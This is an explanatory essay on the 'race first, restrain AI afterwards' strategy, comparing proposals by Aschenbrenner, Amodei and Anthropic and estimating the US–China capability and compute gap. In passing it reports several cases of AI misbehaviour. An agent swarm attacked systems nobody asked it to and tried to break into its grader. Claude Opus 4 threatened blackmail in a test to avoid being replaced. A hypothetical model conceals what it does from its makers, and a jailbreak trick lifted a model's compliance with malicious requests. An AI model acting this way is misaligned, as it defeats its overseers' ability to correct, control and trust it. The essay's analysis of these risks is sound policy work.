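# Winning the AI race first and restraining AI afterwards: the case for it and the case against

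## What does it mean to win the AI race first and restrain AI afterwards?

Some people who debate artificial intelligence (AI) and national security argue that democracies should first win a decisive lead in AI over authoritarian states, and only then slow down, make the technology safer and negotiate limits on it. They think AI is dangerous enough to need limits but too important for an authoritarian state to build first. They are nearly always thinking of China. The policy paper *2028* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented AI labs trying to build the most advanced systems.

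The view has no settled name. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of an "entente" of democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), attacks the idea and reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Race-then-restrain is plainer and covers both parts of the plan.

### The basic concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of model size or training effort, because the frontier shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

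Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run their models. Anthropic attributes most past gains in capability to using more of it. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better training methods, so the side with more chips will tend to find more of those methods. There are two ways to measure who is ahead. A capability lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach what the leader's models can do today. A compute lead is the ratio of one side's computing capacity to the other's. One side can have a large compute lead but only a small capability lead, as is the case now. Anthropic describes a substantial American and allied lead in compute, and says Chinese models are "not far behind".

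Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers shape a model's behavior through training rather than writing its rules line by line, so they cannot look up its goals in the code. Good behavior in a test is only partial evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Tegmark complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which falls well short of keeping them from having bad goals.

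A severe enough alignment failure could lead to loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects the main definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes a starker scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

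Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. AI already does part of this work. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a June 2026 Anthropic report, which says that AI models write 80 percent of the company's code and that its typical engineer produces eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. Anthropic also warns in the report that the rare misalignments of today's models could compound as models build their successors.

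Export controls and distillation both affect how long a lead lasts. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to these goods the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But American law covers the sale of a chip and not remote access to it, so a Chinese company can train its models on restricted chips in a Southeast Asian data center. Distillation is the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader that sells access to its best models therefore helps its rivals to some degree, because they can learn from the outputs without repeating all the work behind them. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

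### Two urgencies

The safety argument for slowing down starts from the premise that AI capabilities grow faster than the ability to understand and control AI systems, and that this gap leads to accidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for thinking that the gap has become dangerous. One is that AI's contribution to its own development has sharply accelerated progress since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

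As a remedy, Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI below the maximum speed without stopping. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the failures that matter. Now, in Amodei's view, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment.

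Experts disagree about how large the risk is. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives no such number. Its contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become, though they largely agree that current methods of managing risk are improving but insufficient. That claim is weaker than Hubinger's, but it is almost enough to support the case for more time.

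The competition argument, which Anthropic's paper makes in some detail, concerns who develops powerful AI first. Authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers to watch and repress their populations, which has limited their reach, and powerful AI could remove that dependence. A government that controls a model with a new ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could also put that ability to military use within weeks. AI speeds up research on semiconductors and biotechnology too, so a lead in AI may become a lead in many other fields. People outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urges the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" at the frontier.

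Someone can want both to win the AI race and to restrain AI, as Amodei does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the same paragraph, he argues for slowing down. The news site Semafor summarized an earlier Amodei essay as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

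Each argument implies that the other's remedy is dangerous. If democracies slow down alone, their rival catches up, which is Leavy's (2026) objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If they speed up, they leave themselves less time for safety work and give the rival a reason to speed up too. Tegmark calls the outcome a suicide race. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but here both sides lose if either builds a machine it cannot control.

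Anthropic concedes much of this in its paper, granting that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. But it takes this as a reason to want a bigger lead. A developer can wait if its rival is two years behind, but not if its rival is two months behind. Race-then-restrain therefore puts competition first and caution afterwards, with the lead making the caution possible. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which criticizes the idea, finds the same reasoning in Amodei's September essay, where democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

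### The argument in seven premises

Spelled out, the case for race-then-restrain runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is near, and it will shift the balance of power between states.
2. A rival's lead in it would be a grave danger.
3. Democracies can win a large lead and hold it.
4. They can turn that lead into safety.
5. The leader can control what it builds in the meantime.
6. The leader will restrain itself once it is ahead.
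7. The rival will then accept limits too.

Therefore democracies should race now and restrain AI afterwards.

The first premise needs a definition of "powerful". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defines it as a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. It would run in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 Amodei thought such a model might be one or two years away but could take considerably longer. Recent progress makes the short estimate hard to dismiss. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely produce a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

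It is less clear whether such a model would also upset the military balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the arguments. Some analysts fear that AI could negate an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defense that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Other skeptics note that brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

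Bauschard objects most strongly to the second premise, calling the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead on test scores but lag in robotics or in using AI in its factories, and a model does not build drones by itself. A lead matters when it lets one side do something specific to the other, such as launch a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor repair. The objection is fair, and advocates should say which lead they fear, but it does not refute the premise. Bauschard also accepts that democracies need enough AI capability to deter and defend, and that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

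Many opponents of racing accept the first two premises in some form. Rendall and colleagues reject racing, even though they think superintelligence could follow quickly once AI matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and they count being overtaken by a rival among the dangers of a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap* and use the premises to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then a race toward it raises both the risk of war between great powers and the risk of losing control of the AI. Bauschard, drawing on a 2025 report by FP Analytics, describes how a race could lead to conflict. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to superintelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

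So the first two premises cannot settle the dispute, which depends on the other five. If the third fails, the leader has no large lead to use. The fourth and seventh describe separate benefits, since a leader could use its time to make its own systems safer even if the rival never signed anything, although that protection would last only until the rival built something comparable. The sixth predicts how governments and companies will behave when they have just won. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year before, despite its chief executive's calls to slow down. This does not refute the premise, which concerns a leader with a far larger lead, but it shows how strong the pressure to keep going is. The fifth premise is the most important, because the remaining ones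 no longer matter if the leader loses control of its own AI on the way to the lead.

The list omits a crux that a reader of *The Hopium Wars* raised in a comment, which is how the danger of losing control of AI compares with the danger of a permanent authoritarian order. Two people could agree on every premise about leads and bargaining and still disagree about this. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is much more likely will accept more risk from a race than someone who fears losing control more.

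### Three other positions

Supporters of an immediate pause want to stop capability advances first and resume them later, if at all. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, describes one version: an international agreement to halt advances until developers can build superintelligence safely. Tegmark would let countries go "full steam ahead" with AI tools that people can control, but would hold back human-level general AI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, much as regulators hold back an unapproved drug. The obstacle is that everyone has to stop. Anthropic's June report, as Goldstein quotes it, says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

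The simplest position is to race for the lead as a goal in itself, with no plan for using it afterwards. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI.

Like supporters of race-then-restrain, advocates of negotiating now want a deal with China, but they would seek it immediately rather than after the United States has won the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does too. It races only because it fears the other will not hold back, so reassurance can change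 the result. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to work on safety, both alone and in cooperation, before it provokes such a race. Anthropic also favors safety talks with Chinese experts, but it expects them to go best when the United States has a large capability advantage. These views differ on whether a growing American lead would make China more willing to deal or more frightened.

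An example shows how the four differ. Suppose an American developer has a new model that its Chinese rival will need six months to match. Testers discover that the model sometimes conceals what it is doing, and they estimate that a real fix will take ten months.

A supporter of an immediate pause would stop work on stronger models and use the six months to seek an agreement that stops the rival too. Someone who only wants to race would patch the worst symptoms and start on the next model. A negotiator would go to Beijing at once, while the gap is still small enough for both sides to gain from a deal, and propose that each side hold back any model with this defect and accept inspection by the other.

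Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and a model that hides things from its makers, and repairing the model would take ten months. An advocate of racing first and restraining AI afterwards would point out that the full repair would leave the developer four months behind. Some advocates would still spend perhaps four months on the most urgent repairs, which would leave a two-month lead. But the full repair would have to wait until tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation had extended the lead to, say, eighteen months. The developer could then take its ten months, still be eight months ahead, and let its government negotiate from that position. Until then, it would keep training more powerful successors to the model, quite possibly with the model's help.

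## Who has proposed this, and how do the versions differ?

Before the best-known plans for using an AI lead appeared, people were already citing AI's dangers as a reason for democracies to lead. In March 2024, the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, published *AI power and British strategy*, which describes AI as both promising and dangerous, with bioweapons among the dangers, and concludes that Britain and the West must therefore lead.

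Two plans followed within months, one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the other from Amodei. Anthropic has since returned to the subject in testimony, essays and a policy paper. The goal in all of them is for democracies to win the race, but they differ considerably on what should happen next, and some include no clear next step.

### Aschenbrenner's two-year margin

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the geopolitics chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had technology twenty to thirty years more advanced and destroyed that army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The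 coalition lost 31 tanks and the Iraqis more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner reasons that if billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

So he wants the United States and its allies to win the AI race, but he expects the final stretch to be extremely dangerous. Recursive self-improvement could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, in an intelligence explosion, and developers would have to work out how to control their systems as they go.

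Aschenbrenner wants those developers to be able to "cash in" part of their lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion or by moving much of their compute from capabilities to alignment research. He hopes for a lead of roughly two years, which would leave room for such a delay. If the lead were only two months, he thinks fear of China would drive the Americans through the explosion without a pause.

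Aschenbrenner thinks it is fanciful to expect a safety treaty before anyone has won the race. He argues that governments will take the risk seriously only when they see how powerful AI is about to become, and by then they will also see that a country that falls a few months behind might never catch up. Each would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the others of cheating. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, one could have overpowered the other by secretly building a few. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would carry the same risk as complete disarmament. This is the best argument for putting the race first, because it explains why restraint would have to come after winning.

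Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal "if and when it becomes clear" that the United States will win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety norms and rules against spreading the most dangerous technologies. He would offer this partly to keep them from making a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western AI projects.

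In this plan the leader slows down and makes its rival an offer, which makes it more complete than most later proposals. Its weak point is timing, because Aschenbrenner gives no test for when an American victory has become clear. He also expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes during the race, so if Washington waits until it is certain of victory, the offer may come after the attack it was meant to prevent.

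The plan also depends on keeping the lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, so his most urgent demand was to lock down the labs.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed his version in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do in fields such as medicine. He found AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and concluded that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He offered the entente strategy as his "current guess" at how to do this. Tegmark quotes the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars*.

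Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as the stick and a share in AI's benefits as the carrot, offered to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The worst adversaries would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than fighting a superior foe. At best, Amodei thought, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

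This plan is attractive because the coalition can recruit one country at a time without first persuading its main rival. Each new member makes staying outside less comfortable.

In the passage, however, the democracies scale quickly with no slowdown, and only their rivals show restraint, by giving up the competition. Amodei does not explain there how the democracies would keep control of what they were building, and Tegmark attacks this gap.

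Amodei also asks more of Beijing than Aschenbrenner does. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference, while Amodei ties the benefits to a strategy for promoting democracy. Elsewhere, Amodei hopes that AI tools dictators cannot block will help dissidents and reformers. A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that Amodei's deal, unlike Aschenbrenner's, might threaten the Communist Party's survival.

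Tegmark reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, also uses the word "entente". RAND does not seem to have published a strategy under that name, but its leadership has links to this line of thought. Jason Matheny, whom the Hoover Institution identifies as RAND's president, wrote the December 2024 report calling for "democratic advantage" together with Zelikow and two others. Amodei also thanks Matheny for comments on a later essay about a coalition of democracies.

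Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Their suggestions include making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

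### The case to Washington in 2025

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the argument to the incoming administration in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They saw a chance to establish a historic advantage for the United States and the free world. They expected powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, by 2027, and called for strong export controls. Later that month, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei defended export controls again, this time as a way to a unipolar world led by the United States and its allies. Both pieces focus on getting and keeping the lead.

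Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave safety more prominence when he testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025. Clark (2025) says in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient", because AI can be misused and can do things its makers never intended.

To illustrate the second danger, Clark described a test in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told the committee that models from every major lab behave similarly in such tests, and that the United States can manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

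Clark had data to support the contrast on misuse. Anthropic had asked several models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The blackmail test is much weaker evidence for the contrast, because it shows a fault in an American model and Clark gave no evidence that American developers fix such faults better than Chinese developers do.

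Clark asked Congress for tighter export controls, more federal capacity to test AI models, and faster adoption of AI across the government, especially in the intelligence agencies. He also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power generation by 2027. He did not say how large the lead should be, and he proposed neither a later slowdown nor an offer to China. In his version, safety work goes on during the race rather than waiting until it is won. That is easier to defend than racing first and restraining AI afterwards, but it does not address the hard case, in which testing finds a problem that takes longer to fix than the lead allows.

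### A buffer to spend

Amodei comes closer to that case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. He does consider a "slight moderation" in the pace feasible.

The first step is to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow them by a few years. The democracies could then use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. Their companies would still compete with each other, so a common legal framework would have to limit that competition.

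Amodei thinks export controls can maintain this buffer for a few years at most, because after that China will make its own chips. The democracies also cannot use all of it, since they have to stay comfortably ahead. If the controls provided three years and the democracies needed to keep one as a margin, they would have two years for extra care. Amodei gives no such figures, and he does not say what discovery or level of capability should make developers start using the buffer.

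The essay also proposes limits on how democracies use AI. Amodei ranks democracies just below the Chinese Communist Party among the actors who might use AI to seize power, partly because AI tools take so few people to operate. He would rule out mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda, and would allow fully autonomous weapons only with great caution. These limits would apply immediately, whatever the size of the lead, and democracies could later use them as a precedent for an international taboo.

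In this version, Amodei offers China nothing beyond that taboo. He writes that he does not see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop developing AI. This is in tension with the entente passage, where such countries eventually give up the competition in exchange for AI's benefits. The two would be consistent if these countries agreed only after years of isolation, but Amodei does not make that argument in the essay.

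### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought that quick action could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Its case rests mainly on compute. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as models do more of the work of building their successors.

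In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and disrupts distillation. By 2028 every frontier lab is American, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. American AI runs much of the world economy. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and so strengthen the lead. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

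In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese labs keep smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models, and by 2028 they are only a few months behind. Their models are slightly weaker, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world, which gives Beijing influence there. Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

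Anthropic cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a small example of the advantage of being first. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average for 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities.

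The company asks policymakers for three things:

1. Close the loopholes in chip controls, including smuggling, foreign data centers and the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for example by making clear in law that it is illegal and helping labs share information about attacks.
3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before Chinese companies can win them over.

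Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety, and it also points out that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government testing center found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

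These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they do not show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, several American labs share the frontier and would still compete with each other. In January, Amodei wanted a common legal framework to deal with this problem, but none of the three requests in the May paper covers it.

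Anthropic writes that a lead is a "prerequisite" for favorable terms with authoritarian states, and it expects safety talks with China to go best from a large lead. It cites no past negotiation to support that expectation, and it does not say what the United States would offer or what limits it would propose.

It is hard to tell from this paper when restraint would begin. Anthropic warns against thinking of the competition as a race with a finish line, since it expects the contest to continue. That is realistic, but a plan to win first and restrain AI afterwards needs some point at which the restraint starts. In the good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody appears to be giving up much of it for the sake of caution. Neither scenario includes a loss of control over an AI system, although that risk is one of the main reasons for wanting a lead.

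Amodei returns to his coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026. He proposes that the members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

Amodei now adds regulation at home. He wants independent experts to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk, and members of the coalition would coordinate these rules. None of this would depend on the coalition first gaining a particular lead.

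Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. Tegmark sets aside the question of motives but remarks that the tobacco and oil industries also came up with creative arguments against regulation. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but Amodei's proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which a company that only wanted to escape regulation would not ask for.

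### The versions compared

| Version | Lead sought | Means | Restraint that follows | Trigger | Offer to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | About two years | Secure labs, computing clusters in the US, work with the military | A slowdown during the intelligence explosion, then nonproliferation and safety norms | "Critical moments" for the slowdown; a clear US victory for the deal | Noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits |
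| Amodei's entente passage, October 2024 | A clear advantage, even if temporary | Secure supply chain, fast scaling, chip controls | None for democracies; rivals give up competing | None for democracies; rivals yield once isolated | AI's benefits, and no fight with a superior foe |
| Clark, June 2025 | No size named | Export controls, new power plants, government adoption | None after winning; federal testing during the race | None named | None named |
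| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | A buffer of a few years at most | Denial of chips and chipmaking equipment | Somewhat slower, more careful development; limits on democracies' own use of AI | None named for the slowdown; limits on use apply now | None beyond a shared taboo on the worst uses |
| Anthropic, *2028*, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, AI exports | No slowdown named; democracies set rules and norms | None named | Safety talks, with no terms named |
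| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026 | No size named | Chip sharing inside a coalition, denial outside it | Mandatory testing and a power to block models | None needed; the rules apply now | Membership, if it meets the standards |

The figures for the lead are less comparable than they look. Aschenbrenner points out that when AI improves very quickly, two years can mean a vast difference in capability. A 12-month lead gives American developers 12 months for safety work however fast AI improves, but faster progress increases the lead's military value and so makes it more frightening to Beijing.

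The missing triggers are a bigger problem, because a leader that has not decided in advance when to slow down can always find a reason to delay, such as a new Chinese model or a leak of chips. Aschenbrenner at least ties his deal to an event, although nobody could say exactly when it had happened. Amodei's calls for pacing in autumn 2026 are more definite about when the leader should hold back than anything in the table.

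Official American policy has mostly adopted the race without the later restraint. Two examples are the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a new Manhattan Project and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race". Neither sets a point after which the United States would slow down or negotiate limits. The government has since moved toward a larger role in AI safety. Amodei welcomes a recent executive order as an incremental step but wants it to go further.

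A government can easily adopt only the first half of race-then-restrain, because that half involves much the same policies as plain racing. An official who cared only about winning could grant all three requests in Anthropic's May paper without committing to anything afterwards. Clark's request for federal testing and Amodei's for a power to block unsafe models are different, since they would give the government some means of checking American developers during the race.

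## How large is the democracies' lead, and can it be held?

Race-then-restrain works only if democracies can win a large lead in AI and hold it. The size of that lead today depends on what one measures. The best American models are only about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American lead in compute is far larger, about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its export controls, according to an estimate that Anthropic cites. How widely companies and armed forces use AI is harder to measure, and each country leads in some fields.

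### The capability lead

Evaluators usually measure this lead by finding the American model whose test results are most similar to a new Chinese model's, then counting the months between the two releases. The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was six months behind. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier.

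The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its comparison of the United States and China runs from 2023 to the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison gives a rough estimate of the gap between the countries. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, which Clark (2026) quotes in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

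| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American models it matches | 6 months overall, 4 months in hacking |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
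| UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

The estimates agree fairly well, and they suggest that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. But they measure the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. Anyone who wants to use a lead needs to know how long the rival will take to match today's best model, and that time can be different. Epoch AI's four-month gap was also a gap of 8 points on its index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that rate would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

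Headlines are a worse guide to the size of the lead. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. A week later, British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did this with none of them.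 The tests covered only hacking, so they don't refute the coding result, but they show that America's lead had not been erased.

Percentages can also mislead. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Gaps this small are easy to find on tests that every good model nearly aces. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of high school competition problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. The unpublished test is better evidence because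 no developer can train a model on its questions.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) that it scored 46 or 47 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. That put it 11 to 12 points, or about a fifth, behind the leading closed models. China Daily put the gap at 3 percent in the same season.

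All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. If an American lab withholds its best model for three months, its real lead is three months longer than the measured one, unless Chinese labs do the same.

### The compute lead

Anthropic's figures for compute measure two different things. One compares what two companies make, and puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, or ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. This comparison understates the American side, because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The other, an estimate of 11 to 1, compares the compute that American and Chinese AI developers could use. It is lower, presumably because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China has chips from other sources.

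A country with a tenth of the compute can be only six months behind, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A follower can therefore reach the leader's present level later without ever having as many chips. If *R* is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and the follower's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of *g* each year, then the follower matches the leader's present model after log *R* / log *g* years.

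Suppose better methods triple what the follower can get from a chip each year. If it starts with one-eleventh of the leader's compute and adds no chips, it needs about 26 months to reach the leader's current level. If it also triples its stock of chips each year, its effective compute grows ninefold annually and it needs about 13 months. These growth rates are illustrative, but the results are close to the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in.

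The actual gap is smaller. On the faster of those two assumptions, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 3 to 1, so Chinese developers are doing much better than a ratio of 11 to 1 would predict. They may have more chips than the official picture suggests, be learning from American models, or be very skilled. They can also put most of their chips into training, while American companies need a lot of compute to serve customers.

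The Next Web reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, against $12.4 billion in China. The United States leads by only a few months despite this 23-fold advantage, though the comparison leaves out state funding, which matters more in China.

### Adoption and national power

Even a two-year American lead might not settle which country is more powerful. Bauschard objects that a country can lead on test scores and lag in factories and drones, and some evidence supports this. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford report. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for human-level general AI and want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

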